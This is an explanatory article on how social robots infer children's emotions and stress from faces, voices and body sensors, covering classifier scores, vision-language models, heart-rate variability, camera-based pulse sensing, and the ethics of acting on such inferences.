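# Emotion and stress detection by social robots, and the ethics of acting on inferred states

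## From sensor reading to inferred state

Emotion and stress detection by social robots is the attempt to infer a nearby person's feelings from cameras, microphones, wristbands and other sensors. Much of the research concerns children, especially autistic children, for whom engineers and therapists have built robots that play imitation games, tell stories and help a child practise naming feelings. Other projects place robots in classrooms as tutors, or in hospitals to distract children from procedures. A robot that could detect boredom or distress might change its behaviour in response. Most of the ethical questions arise because the robot would then be acting on something the child never told it.

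A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Chatbots don't count because they have no body. Social robots often have a human or animal shape and a face with visible eyes. *Are friends electric?*, a 2020 article on relationships with robots, points out that these features give people familiar social cues. NAO, the model researchers use most often with children, is a humanoid 58 centimetres tall made by SoftBank Robotics.

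The wider field is called affective computing. Rosalind Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, dates her definition of it to 1995: "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". She came to the idea as an engineer working on computer vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she kept running into the problem of how a machine could find what matters to a person, which better image filters did not solve.

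### The chain in one example

In an invented example, a nine-year-old girl is playing a memory game with a NAO robot and frowns in the sixth round. The robot's camera records the frown, and a wristband records a faster pulse. The robot infers that she is stressed and offers her a break.

The signal is what a sensor records, here a run of video frames and a pulse trace. Software then computes quantities from the signal, called features, such as how far her brows have dropped since the start of the game or a rise in heart rate from 88 to 104 beats a minute. Features are still only measurements, and a pulse of 104 could come from worry or from having just run up the stairs.

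The system needs a rule to turn measurements into a word. A designer can write the rule by hand, so that a lowered brow plus ten extra heartbeats a minute yields "stressed". Or a machine-learning model can derive it from example recordings, each with a reference label, which is somebody's judgement of what the person in that recording was feeling. In that case, before the girl sits down, somebody has already looked at other children, or quite possibly adults, and decided which of them were stressed. The word on her record can mean no more than what the labellers understood by it.

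The output is the inferred state, an emotion, mood or stress level that the system attributes to the child without her having told it. The intervention is anything the robot or an adult then does because of that result. It can be as mild as pausing a game or as serious as a referral to child protection, and the same chain of steps could lead to either.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. The wristband may slip. The software may measure the brows correctly while the girl squints at a bright window. Or the inference may be right but the break a mistake, because she was close to beating her own record and wanted to go on. In practice, problems often start with the signal. For *Challenges in Observing the Emotions of Children with Autism*, Barkana, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2024) recorded 33 autistic children in Poland, North Macedonia, Turkey and the United Kingdom as they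 played with Kaspar, a child-sized University of Hertfordshire robot with a simplified human face. The team reported 29 per cent availability for eye-gaze data and 6 per cent for voice data.

### Emotion, stress and the reference label

Engineers who want a robot to infer emotions have to decide what an emotion is, a question psychology has not settled. When Picard read the research, she found more than a hundred definitions and no agreement among them. Robot researchers mostly use two schemes. One treats emotions as categories, usually the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman identified in facial expressions (anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust), to which software commonly adds "neutral". The other places a feeling on scales of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. *Affective Communication for Socially Assistive Robots (SARs) for Children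 with Autism* (Cano, González and colleagues, 2021) explains that some versions add dominance, the degree of control over the emotion.

The choice matters for the memory game. A system that uses the seven categories cannot output "stressed" because the word is not on its list. It would have to return anger or fear, and someone would have to decide that this counts as stress. A system that uses scales could place the girl at "somewhat unpleasant, fairly activated", which is closer. But her pulse is mainly evidence of activation. Similar bodily responses can accompany different emotions, a point the 2021 review traces to the Cannon–Bard theory, and a racing heart occurs with delight as well as dread. The "unpleasant" rating therefore rests almost entirely on her frown.

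Stress is a person's response to a demand they find hard to meet. It involves both feelings and bodily changes, but the two do not always match. A child may sweat while playing a game she loves, or sit still through one she hates.

Researchers can measure how stressed people feel by asking them. In *Calming Robot Pitches?*, van Roij, Barakova and colleagues (2026) gave 27 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 ten minutes to build a LEGO taxi. They shuffled the page numbers of the instructions so that each child depended on a small robot to name the next page. Before and after the game, the children coloured in a drawing of a thermometer to show how nervous or worried they felt. The scores rose during the game, and it made no difference whether the robot spoke in a higher or a lower voice. The robot did not infer the children's stress. It tracked their faces with a camera only to keep eye contact, and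 everything it said came from a script of 27 speaking turns.

Physiological signals can differ from what bystanders infer from behaviour. Picard describes Jodie, a young autistic woman who learned that an event at which she was due to speak would start half an hour late. Upset, she paced until a friend told her that pacing was not helping. Her wristband measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. It fell while she paced, rose when she switched to repetitive movements, and peaked during her talk. When the friend saw the graph, he promised not to interfere with her pacing again. Picard counts this in favour of objective data, and Jodie did benefit. Yet she had already told the friend that she thought pacing helped, and he had overruled her. He gave more weight to a single evening's trace than to her own word, which is a little worrying because a trace can be wrong.

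When a trained model infers the state, the result depends heavily on who supplied the reference labels. They can come from the child, as with the thermometer, or from a parent, a therapist, or an annotator who watches the video afterwards. Outside observers have particular difficulty with autistic children. In their guidelines for emotion recognition in robot-supported autism therapy, Wrobel, Bartl-Pokorny and colleagues (2026) report that even qualified therapists find it difficult to determine what these children feel.

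Some projects label children's emotions without any human judgement of the child. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (Bhattacharjee, Srinet and colleagues, 2025), a NAO robot called each of 15 autistic children by name twelve times during three to five minutes of free play. The team extracted 48,891 video frames and labelled them by running two existing face classifiers and taking a weighted average of the outputs that counted one classifier twice as much as the other. Both classifiers had been trained on the same public collection of 35,887 face images. The team then multiplied the score for "neutral" by 0.7, since such classifiers tend to overuse it, and trained a new model to reproduce the result. A high score for that model means that it agrees with the two earlier classifiers. The labels include no judgement by a child, a parent or the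 psychologist who sat in on the sessions. The children's expressions could not have changed what NAO did, because it called their names according to a preset procedure and the team ran the classifiers on recordings.

### Who does the inferring

In much of the research, a person infers the user's state through a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which someone hidden controls the robot while it appears to act by itself. That person may control anything from a few scripted lines and gestures to all of the robot's behaviour, according to *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021). The method is also common outside work with children. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies, of which 24 used this method, more than used any other form of control. In ten, the robot reacted to the person independently.

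In a Wizard-of-Oz version of the memory game, a researcher behind a screen sees the girl frown, thinks she has had enough and presses a key that makes NAO offer the break. A script could produce the same scene by offering every child a break after the sixth round, whether or not the child frowned. Software infers a state only in the original version, but the girl sees the same thing in all three and may walk away from any of them believing that the robot understood her. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* treats this as a matter of trust. People who overestimate a robot's abilities expect the same of the next robot, so researchers may have a duty to be open about what the machine can do.

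In the Kaspar sessions, an adult judged the child's movements and worked the robot from a keypad, triggering praise when the child copied a movement correctly and a neutral reply and another try when the child did not. The robot responded by itself only when the child activated one of its touch sensors. The adult's control was not always hidden, since adults who use Kaspar sometimes hand the child the keypad. Barkana and colleagues describe a future automatic version in which the robot detects that a child is bored and suggests a song or a funny game, which would also free the therapist from operating the keypad. Wrobel and colleagues aim for an "affective loop", which combines perceiving a child's emotions with influencing them, but they acknowledge that reliable emotion recognition for autistic children does not yet exist.

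### What 105 studies did

*Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* (Cano, Vásconez et al., 2026), a review published in September, makes it easier to judge how typical these cases are. It covers 105 studies from January 2014 to mid-June 2026, selected from 568 records in four databases. Each study involved children, a physical robot and some emotional or social element. Seventy-two concern autism, and 29 used NAO. The review separates the sensor, the feature and the state that researchers typically infer, much as the chain above does. Many studies drew on several sources at once, so the counts overlap.

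| Source | Examples of features | What researchers typically infer | Studies (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | movement, posture, gesture | emotion, engagement | 72 |
| Face | expressions, positions of facial points | emotion, valence, engagement | 68 |
| Task | accuracy, response time, requests for help | engagement, learning | 37 |
| Gaze | direction, length of fixation | attention, engagement | 24 |
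| Voice | pitch, intensity | emotion, engagement | 23 |
| Heat | temperature of the face | arousal, stress | 20 |
| Physiology | heart rate, skin conductance | arousal, stress, attention | 18 |
| Touch | patterns of contact | engagement | 9 |

Sixty studies described feelings as discrete emotions, and 21 used valence, arousal or stress. Studies with physiological signals were the most likely to use the second set of terms. The correlation between using these signals and using those terms was 0.44, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The choice of sensor therefore partly determines what a study can find, since cameras tend to yield emotions and wristbands tend to yield stress.

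The two largest counts are easy to misread because some of the studies they include are about children reading a robot's emotional displays. In *Fully robotic social environment for teaching and practicing affective interaction*, Soleiman, Moradi and colleagues (2023) used robots to teach six autistic children to recognise happiness, sadness, anger and fear, so "emotion recognition" there is a skill the child learns. The children improved over nine sessions. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) were interested in how a robot's facial and bodily displays of emotion affect children who cooperate with it in play. Both papers belong in a review of affective computing, but neither aim requires a machine that can tell what a child feels.

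The techniques used are a better guide to how much machines infer. Cano and colleagues found machine learning in 21 studies, Wizard-of-Oz or similar human control in 14, and large language models or other generative AI in three. Scripted behaviour was also common, but they did not count it, and they did not systematically record whether systems worked in real time. The count of 21 is therefore only a rough measure of automation. It excludes robots that apply a hand-written threshold to heart rate, and it can include studies like the name-calling one, where the learning model did not affect the robot's behaviour.

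Few robots sense, infer and adapt by themselves, and many of the "emotion-aware" robots in the literature infer nothing automatically. Barkana and colleagues found the same in autism therapy, where most robot studies involved no automatic emotion recognition, even when they set out to teach emotional skills. If children grew calmer or more talkative with a robot that doesn't recognize emotions automatically, the cause may be the script, or a therapist who knows the child and operates the robot from a keypad. Such a result is not evidence that software could replace the therapist.

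The review also found that papers commonly reported ethics approval or informed consent, but were less consistent in reporting on privacy, data governance and long-term retention. They often did not state who had access to the recordings, whether others could reuse them, or when the team would delete them. Cano and colleagues therefore could not determine whether the projects handled children's data to comparable standards. If the memory game had been one of these studies, its paper would probably have reported the parents' consent, but might well not have stated how long the team would keep the video of the frown or who could run a later classifier on it.

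## Facial expression and emotion

A camera records the girl's frown as a grid of pixels, and software turns it into a word such as "sad" in several steps. It first finds the face and crops the image around it. A landmark detector then marks the corners of the eyes, the ends of the brows, points along the outline of the lips and other features. Because it marks the same points on every face, the software can rotate and scale each image to a standard position and measure the distances and angles between them. When the girl frowns, the distance between her brows and her eyes shrinks.

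Some systems go on to estimate action units, which are coded movements of one facial muscle or muscle group. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the lip corners. Ekman and Wallace Friesen published this code in 1978 as the Facial Action Coding System. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of the evidence linking faces to feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues stress that the code only describes movement. Human coders train for many weeks to spot movements such as a lowered brow, which they record without interpreting.

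Other systems use learned features. A neural network trained on many images turns the cropped face into a long list of numbers that help it tell images apart. A therapist who doubts a brow action unit can replay the video to check it, but nobody can check a learned feature this way because it doesn't correspond to a named facial movement.

In the last step, a classifier gives each emotion on its list a raw number, z, and usually converts these numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

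score for "sad" = e^z(sad) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all the emotions on the list)

Every score then lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.

### What a score of 0.8 for "sad" means

Suppose the software gives the girl's frown 0.56 for "sad", 0.30 for "neutral" and 0.14 in total for the other five emotions. If a designer deletes "neutral" from the list, the remaining scores are rescaled to add up to 1, and "sad" rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.70, or 0.8, even though her face has not changed. The score rates "sad" relative to the other labels on the list, so it depends on which labels are included.

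Developers can check whether about 80 per cent of the faces that score 0.8 for "sad" carry that label. If so, the score is a fair estimate of how often people would give that label to similar images. It is not automatically an 80 per cent chance that the person is sad, and it does not measure how sad they are, since an exaggerated pout can score higher than real grief on a still face.

Those people often disagree. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) used video clips that ten annotators had each labelled with one of seven emotions. All ten agreed on only 3,114 of the 11,697 test clips, or 27 per cent. When six annotators choose "neutral" and four choose "sad", the usual scoring counts "sad" as a mistake, just like "angry", which nobody chose. On clips where annotators disagreed, 62 per cent of the wrong answers from one AI model, Qwen3-VL,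 matched a minority vote. The team estimated the rate expected by chance at 43 per cent by shuffling the wrong answers among comparable clips. Some of the model's errors are therefore reasonable readings of an ambiguous face, and it reads expressions better than its accuracy suggests. But the annotators only reported how a face looked to them, and nobody knows what the people in the clips felt.

### How a vision-language model does it

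A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It needs no landmarks, action units or fixed list of emotions. Given a picture and a question such as "Does this face express sadness?", it answers using associations between images and words learned in training.

Researchers can get an emotion score from a vision-language model (VLM) by having it write a rating or by reading off the probability it assigns to "yes" as the first word of its answer. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, agreement between two experts was 0.47. Eleven VLMs averaged 0.43 with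 an individual expert when they wrote ratings, and 0.55 when the team used the "yes" probabilities. Across all 40 emotions, agreement between experts was only 0.20.

A model's "yes" probability can look misleadingly low, and is informative only when compared with the same model's probabilities for other faces. For one portrait, Gemma 4 gave "elation" a probability of only 0.011, but this was higher than its figure for 84 per cent of the other portraits, and three of the four experts had seen elation in the face.

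Prompt wording also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance with a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions per face, and 0.43 without that requirement. This may help explain why published results for the same model conflict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs, and GPT-4o came last with 23 per cent. GPT-5 did barely better, and both often answered "neutral" when an image was blurry. Yet GPT-4o came first among the models in *Reading Smiles* (2025), where it alone received a longer prompt that also asked about eyebrow position, eye openness and visible teeth.

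| Source | Material | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 11,072 photographs | Gemini 2.5 Flash (best of 20) | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11,072 photographs | GPT-5 | 23% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 11,697 video clips | Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 47% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 11,697 video clips | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 58% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 11,697 video clips | Qwen3-VL after extra training on such clips | 75% |

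Results for larger and newer models are harder to find. On *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark that uses more than faces, Gemini 3 classified 61 per cent of 800 samples correctly. A version of Qwen 3 with extra training reached 70 per cent but produced more false positives.

Accuracy varies widely between emotions. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, eleven of the 20 models scored above 80 per cent on happiness, and none did better than about 20 per cent on contempt. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on emotions whose names are rarer in English books, with a correlation of 0.79 across eleven emotions. They also found that shuffling the frames of a video barely changed VLMs' accuracy, so the models made little use of how an expression develops. VLMs usually receive only a sample of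 frames. Sixteen frames from a ten-second clip are about 0.6 seconds apart, so they can miss the briefest expressions, which last between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. A robot built on such a model would recognise an obvious smile more reliably than a brief look of helplessness.

### A robot that acted on faces and voices

Faria, Godkin and Ayrosa (2025), in *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing*, describe a NAO robot that went from camera input to response in real time. Seven girls and seven boys aged five to eight each spent ten minutes with the robot. They chatted with it, copied its gestures, walked hand in hand with it, taught it about animals and watched it dance. A parent and a clinical psychologist were present.

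For faces, the software combined landmark distances and angles, measures of edges and texture, and learned features from an existing image network. Two classifiers each produced probabilities for seven categories. A third model merged these, giving more weight to the more confident classifier and taking its own recent results into account. For speech, the software computed 950 features, such as pitch and energy, from clips of seven to ten seconds. Two neural networks then classified each clip as angry, happy, surprised or neutral, with no label for a child who sounded frightened or sad. The software merged their results by the same method it used for faces.

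The robot analysed the child's face and voice in parallel as separate channels, and either could interrupt the session. When negative expressions had been the most common over the past minute, NAO paused, talked to the child and then played a song or danced. The speech channel worked in much the same way. The team added up the results from both channels only when analysing the sessions afterwards, so the robot had no way to weigh, for example, a sad face against a happy voice.

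| Channel | Material for training and offline tests | Offline accuracy | Live accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4,900 photographs of 70 people posing expressions; 30,600 video frames of six adults watching emotional films | 92% | 85% |
| Speech | More than 35,000 acted or emotional recordings in several languages | 98% | 83% |

Each photograph was labelled with the expression the person had been told to pose, and each video frame with the reaction the team expected the film to produce. None of the labels came from people's own accounts of their feelings. An offline score of 92 per cent therefore means that the software usually matched the instructed expression or the expected reaction. All the faces belonged to adults, so the score does not measure accuracy on children's faces.

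The live figures are harder to interpret because Faria and colleagues do not explain what they scored them against, which could have been the psychologist's judgement, a researcher's reading of the video or something else. Live accuracy was above 90 per cent for happiness and neutral, but these were by far the most common outputs, and 90 per cent of the facial readings during the walk were neutral. A system can score well on such a mix of expressions while missing most of the frightened children.

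There is some sign that the facial software missed fear. On an emotion scale from 0 to 100, the children averaged 29 for anxiety and 20 for fear, significantly more than their mothers. The software scored fear at 5 per cent or less in every stage and did not measure anxiety. The two measures use different units and are not directly comparable, but a moderately anxious child with a neutral face would produce this pattern.

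Three girls, aged five and six, showed mainly negative expressions for over a minute. The robot NAO then danced and played music, and their expressions became neutral or positive. Faria and colleagues count this as successful emotion regulation. But the study had no comparison group, so the girls may instead have got used to the robot or taken comfort from their mothers, whom all seven girls in the study wanted nearby.

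The speech software detected anger in a few cases, mostly while the robot was dancing. The team concluded that the children were actually surprised and excited. They were probably right, but they based this on the situation rather than the software's output.

### From the face to the feeling

Even perfect software could detect only that a girl is frowning. To conclude that she is sad, a designer has to assume that sad people usually frown (reliability) and that people rarely frown when they are not sad (specificity). Both assumptions also have to hold across people, situations and cultures (generalisability).

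Specificity is easy to overlook. Sad people reliably blink, but blinking is not a sign of sadness because everyone else blinks too. Barrett and colleagues call inferring a feeling from a face a reverse inference. It requires the probability of sadness given a frown, whereas studies of reliability measure the probability of a frown given sadness. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence for reliability and specificity, 40 to 69 as moderate and 20 to 39 as weak. They also require validity, meaning independent evidence that the person was in the supposed state, which studies almost never test. They recommend calling a movement a smile or a frown until it meets all four criteria, rather than an expression of happiness or sadness, a distinction that also matters in law.

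Studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise have found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But a link can be stronger than chance and still fail most of the time. Across the studies, facial movements were not reliable or specific enough to diagnose any of the six emotions.

A later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, tested the idea of standard expressions using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotion categories. This was a favourable test because actors are trained to make feelings visible, yet only fear, happiness and surprise had facial configurations with even moderate reliability and specificity. Children who are not performing for anyone may well be harder to read.

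*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) reports that people shown a scowling face may see sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. Answers vary far more when people can respond more freely than when they choose from a short list, which typically leaves out options such as "confused" or "has a stomach ache". Older experiments seemed to find much more agreement. In a large meta-analysis Barrett cites, in which 95 per cent of the studies used short lists, people from Western countries picked the expected emotion about 85 per cent of the time, and people from less similar cultures about 72 per cent.

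The evidence that facial expressions of emotion generalise across cultures is weakest in small-scale societies. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies in northern Tanzania. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2019 review, Trobriand Islanders took the supposed face of fear to mean that the person intended to attack. A robot that misread a child in this way would mistake a threat for a plea for comfort, or the reverse.

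### The case for regular links

Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and other psychologists defend a more regular connection between emotion and expression. In their view, each emotion has a typical expression, or prototype, and real expressions vary around it. People also mask their feelings, follow social rules about what to show, and have something like local accents in expression. On this account, an angry person's smile doesn't count against the prototype, because other processes have altered the expression.

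Defenders also argue that researchers have studied too narrow a range of expressions. Keltner and colleagues propose more than 20, which involve the head, gaze and posture as well as the face. Embarrassment, for example, combines a controlled smile with turning the head away and down. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, likewise argue that real expressions are movements of the whole body in context, which still photographs of faces cannot capture. If so, some of the poor reliability in older studies may come from their methods.

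Their best evidence comes from large samples. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024, analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish people's emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings, which Barrett and her colleagues do not dispute.

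Both sides accept that expressions track feelings better than chance and that they vary widely. They disagree about how much variation is compatible with the idea of a prototype, and about whether context adjusts a meaning the face already has or helps to create that meaning. For a robot, the strength of the link between expression and feeling matters more than its origin. A pattern that emerges from tens of thousands of videos may be real but too weak to support a judgement about one child in one moment. Samples from industrialised regions also don't refute the findings from the Hadza. The large study strengthens the case for using faces to learn about groups, but it doesn't overturn the 2019 conclusion about reading individuals.

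Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, set out a third view, in which parts of an expression come from how a person judges a situation. A lowered brow might then mean "this is difficult", whatever the person feels about the difficulty. This seems a more promising reading of the frown in the memory game than either "sad" or "stressed", and a tutor robot could use it without guessing at an emotion. The view is still a hypothesis, and would need the same tests of reliability and specificity.

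### Hard cases and context

A child who receives a present she dislikes may smile and say thank you. Her polite smile can include raised cheeks (action unit 6), which appear together with action unit 12 in the proposed expression of happiness. Some designers would check for action unit 6 to identify polite smiles, and this check can mistake hers for a happy one. The photographs labelled "happy" in the NAO system's training data show people who were told to smile, so a classifier trained on them will probably label a polite smile happy as well.

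People often frown when they concentrate, so a frown is not specific to anger. The lowered brow, action unit 4, is part of the proposed expressions of anger, fear and sadness, but also of confusion and pain. If a system has no label for concentration and classifies a child frowning over a puzzle as angry, the robot may interrupt her just as she is about to solve it.

Tears of relief are even harder to recognize. If a boy cries when his lost dog comes home, action units will not capture his tears, because they record only muscle movements, and the rest of his face may closely resemble sadness. "Relief" is not among the usual seven categories, and adding it would not solve the problem, because people struggle to see relief in a still face. In the study by Hallmen and colleagues, four experts rated one portrait 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief on a scale from 0 to 7. Someone who saw the dog return would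 easily recognize the boy's relief. Barrett shows the importance of context with a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Without the rest of the picture, she seems to be screaming in terror.

Context can therefore resolve an ambiguous facial expression. In the study of actors, people's judgements of the same photographs changed when they also read the scenario. Even without a face, the situation can be enough to infer an emotion. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested whether models could predict which emotion a picture evokes in viewers. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 71 per cent of 692 pictures, but it missed all 22 that evoked anger.

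That success also shows the risk of relying on context, because a prediction based on the situation describes what people usually feel. A robot that knows a child has just lost a game could output "sad" for every child who loses, including one who finds it funny. The more the robot relies on such context, the less its output depends on the individual child, and its accuracy could rise while it misjudges the children who react unusually. More personal context would help, such as how this child normally looks when she concentrates, but a robot that meets her for ten minutes has little of it.

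A robot can also ask children how they feel. After each activity, NAO asked the children questions such as "What did you feel when performing the task?" and offered answers that included joy, fear and boredom. Five-year-olds may not always answer accurately, and some will say what they think the robot wants to hear. Still, an answer like "bored" or "scared" gives an adult information that the speech categories did not include. Faria and colleagues converted the answers to text and used software to sort them into positive, neutral and negative.

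## Bodily arousal and stress

A child can smile politely at a present she dislikes, but she has much less control over her pulse and sweat glands, which is one reason designers add body sensors to robots. These sensors can show fairly well how activated a body is. It is harder to tell whether the activation amounts to stress, or whether the child feels stressed.

### A fast response and a slow one

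The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, glands and blood vessels without conscious effort and responds to demands within seconds. Its sympathetic branch ("fight or flight") speeds up the heart, makes the palms sweat and narrows small blood vessels in the skin. Its parasympathetic branch ("rest and digest") slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve. When a child is frightened, sympathetic activity rises and the vagus nerve slows her heart less than before.

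The hormonal response takes much longer. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland to release a hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to produce cortisol. Some cortisol reaches the saliva, where researchers can measure it without drawing blood.

Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, recorded responses to both kinds of stress in six healthy adults. Each spent one session resting, one that included 15 minutes of hard cycling, and one that included a mock job interview and mental arithmetic. Average heart rate rose from 68 beats a minute at rest to 176 on the bicycle and 97 during the interview session. Skin conductance also rose more on the bicycle. Cortisol hardly changed after the cycling, but in the interview session it peaked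 40 to 60 minutes after the tasks began.

The team then trained a model to sort ten-minute stretches of the recordings into rest, physical stress, psychological stress and recovery from each kind. With the wearable sensors alone, the model recognised 83 per cent of the physical stress and 50 per cent of the psychological stress, and it labelled the other half as rest. Adding cortisol raised the figure for psychological stress to 83 per cent. The percentages fit one stretch of psychological stress per person, so the model probably recognised it in five people out of six instead of three.

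A robot could not use cortisol in this way. The team froze the saliva samples and analysed them later in a batch. It estimated the values between samples by drawing a straight line from each to the next, so each estimate depended partly on a later sample. A ten-minute memory game would also end at least half an hour before the cortisol peak.

### What each sensor picks up

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the easiest signal to interpret. A wristband passes a tiny current between two electrodes, and sweat makes the skin conduct it better. Only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system drives the sweat glands, so a rise indicates sympathetic activation, whether the cause is an exam question, a joke or a warm room.

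The wristband measures blood volume pulse (BVP) with a small light on its underside. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the amount that returns to the sensor changes with every heartbeat. Software finds the peaks in this signal and uses the times between them to calculate both heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV). Because both features come from the same signal, a loose strap spoils both, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

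The Empatica E4 is a research wristband that records EDA and BVP. *Putting the usability of wearable technology in forensic psychiatry to the test* reports that researchers have validated its HRV measurements only at rest or with very little movement, and a child playing with a robot rarely sits that still. The paper describes EDA as useful for strong and sustained stressors, but a child's worry over one card may be neither.

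Skin temperature falls when sympathetic activity narrows the blood vessels in the fingers or the tip of the nose, because less warm blood reaches the surface. The change takes several seconds to appear, and a draught can also cool the skin.

### Two pulses compared

A resting heart does not beat like a metronome. It speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as she breathes out, and the vagus nerve causes most of this variation. The usual short-term measure is RMSSD, the square root of the mean squared difference between successive beat intervals:

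RMSSD = √(the mean of (each interval − the interval before it)²)

If four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the heart rate is about 74 beats a minute. The differences between successive intervals are 40, −50 and 40. Their squares are 1,600, 2,500 and 1,600, with a mean of 1,900, so RMSSD, the square root of that mean, is about 44 milliseconds. If the intervals are instead 600, 605, 598 and 603 milliseconds, the heart rate is about 100 beats a minute. The differences are 5, −7 and 5, the mean of their squares is 33, and RMSSD is about 6 milliseconds.

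The faster pulse is also more even because the vagus nerve is having less effect. Smartwatch software would tend to score this pattern as stress, but it is not specific to stress. Fear, delight and exertion each reduce the influence of the vagus nerve, so a girl could produce those four intervals while waiting for an injection, after hearing that she is getting a puppy or after running up the stairs.

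Heart rate variability isn't fully reliable either. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, RMSSD, a measure of this variability, fell from 210 to 18 milliseconds during the cycling, but only to 202 during the interview and arithmetic.

Movement can produce a far larger error than any of these effects. If it makes the sensor miss the beat between the last two intervals of the faster pulse, the software records 600, 605 and 1,201 milliseconds. RMSSD then jumps from 6 to about 421, which makes a racing heart look deeply relaxed. Good software discards implausible intervals, but it needs enough clean ones to replace them. According to *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*, the conventional minimum recording is five minutes, although researchers have proposed periods as short as ten seconds. The four intervals used here only illustrate the arithmetic and are far too few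 for judging a child.

### Sensing without a wristband

Some children will not wear a wristband, but a robot with a camera may be able to measure their pulse without one. Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin of the face and changes its colour very slightly. People cannot see the change, but a camera can record it, most clearly in green light, which blood absorbs strongly. Software averages the colour over the cheeks or forehead in each frame and searches these averages for a repeating pattern.

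The accuracy of measuring heart rate from video depends heavily on the software. *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates* (Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 45 young adults, before and after push-ups and sit-ups, in bright and dim light. The average error ranged from 1.1 beats a minute for the best method to 9.1 for the worst, which was hardly better than always guessing the average heart rate (10.8). On an older public collection of videos, the method that had done best in this test did worse than guessing the average.

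Five of the eight methods became significantly less accurate when the heart rate was raised, which is when accuracy matters most for detecting stress. Dim light significantly affected only two methods, and both did slightly better in it. However, all the participants had lighter skin (types I to III of the six on the Fitzpatrick scale). *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings*, a 2026 webcam study, found that darker skin and more movement increased the error, and that brighter light reduced it, especially for people with darker skin. Acharya and colleagues may therefore have understated the effect of dim light in a class of children with varied skin tones.

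Heart rate variability is harder to measure with a camera. Their camera took 25 frames a second, or one every 40 milliseconds. The calm and racing pulses in the worked example differ in RMSSD by 38 milliseconds, which is less than the time between two frames. Software can estimate where a peak falls between frames, but small timing errors would matter a great deal. *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit* used 60-second windows to measure trends rather than beat-to-beat variation. There is also little evidence on children. *Measurement of heart rate and respiratory rate using remote photoplethysmography in paediatrics*, published by Haas-Ferrua, Giaccardi and colleagues in March 2026, is a plan for a trial that would compare video readings with standard monitoring in young patients.

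A thermal camera records the heat that skin gives off. Software usually tracks the tip of the nose and treats a drop in temperature as a sign of sympathetic nervous activity. A child's breath also warms and cools it, and a child who has just come in from the playground needs about 15 minutes indoors before the readings are useful.

The sensor can also go inside the robot. AffectaPocket is a 7 by 4 by 3 centimetre robot that anxious children can hold and squeeze while they play a rhythm game. Datta and Frederiksen (2026) built a light sensor into the robot's back and compared its readings with those of a commercial heart-rate sensor (*Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots*). Twenty-six people, nearly all of them adults, held the robot for two minutes and pressed its buttons during the middle 40 seconds.

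The robot's heart-rate readings were wrong by 29 per cent on average. The team then discarded readings taken during rapid movement and smoothed those from the next five seconds, which cut the error to 23 per cent but removed 42 per cent of the samples. In the memory game, the girl's heart rate rose from 88 to 104 beats per minute, and an error of 23 per cent would be large enough to hide that rise. Averaged over the whole test, the readings came within five beats of the reference, so the sensor may be adequate for slow trends.

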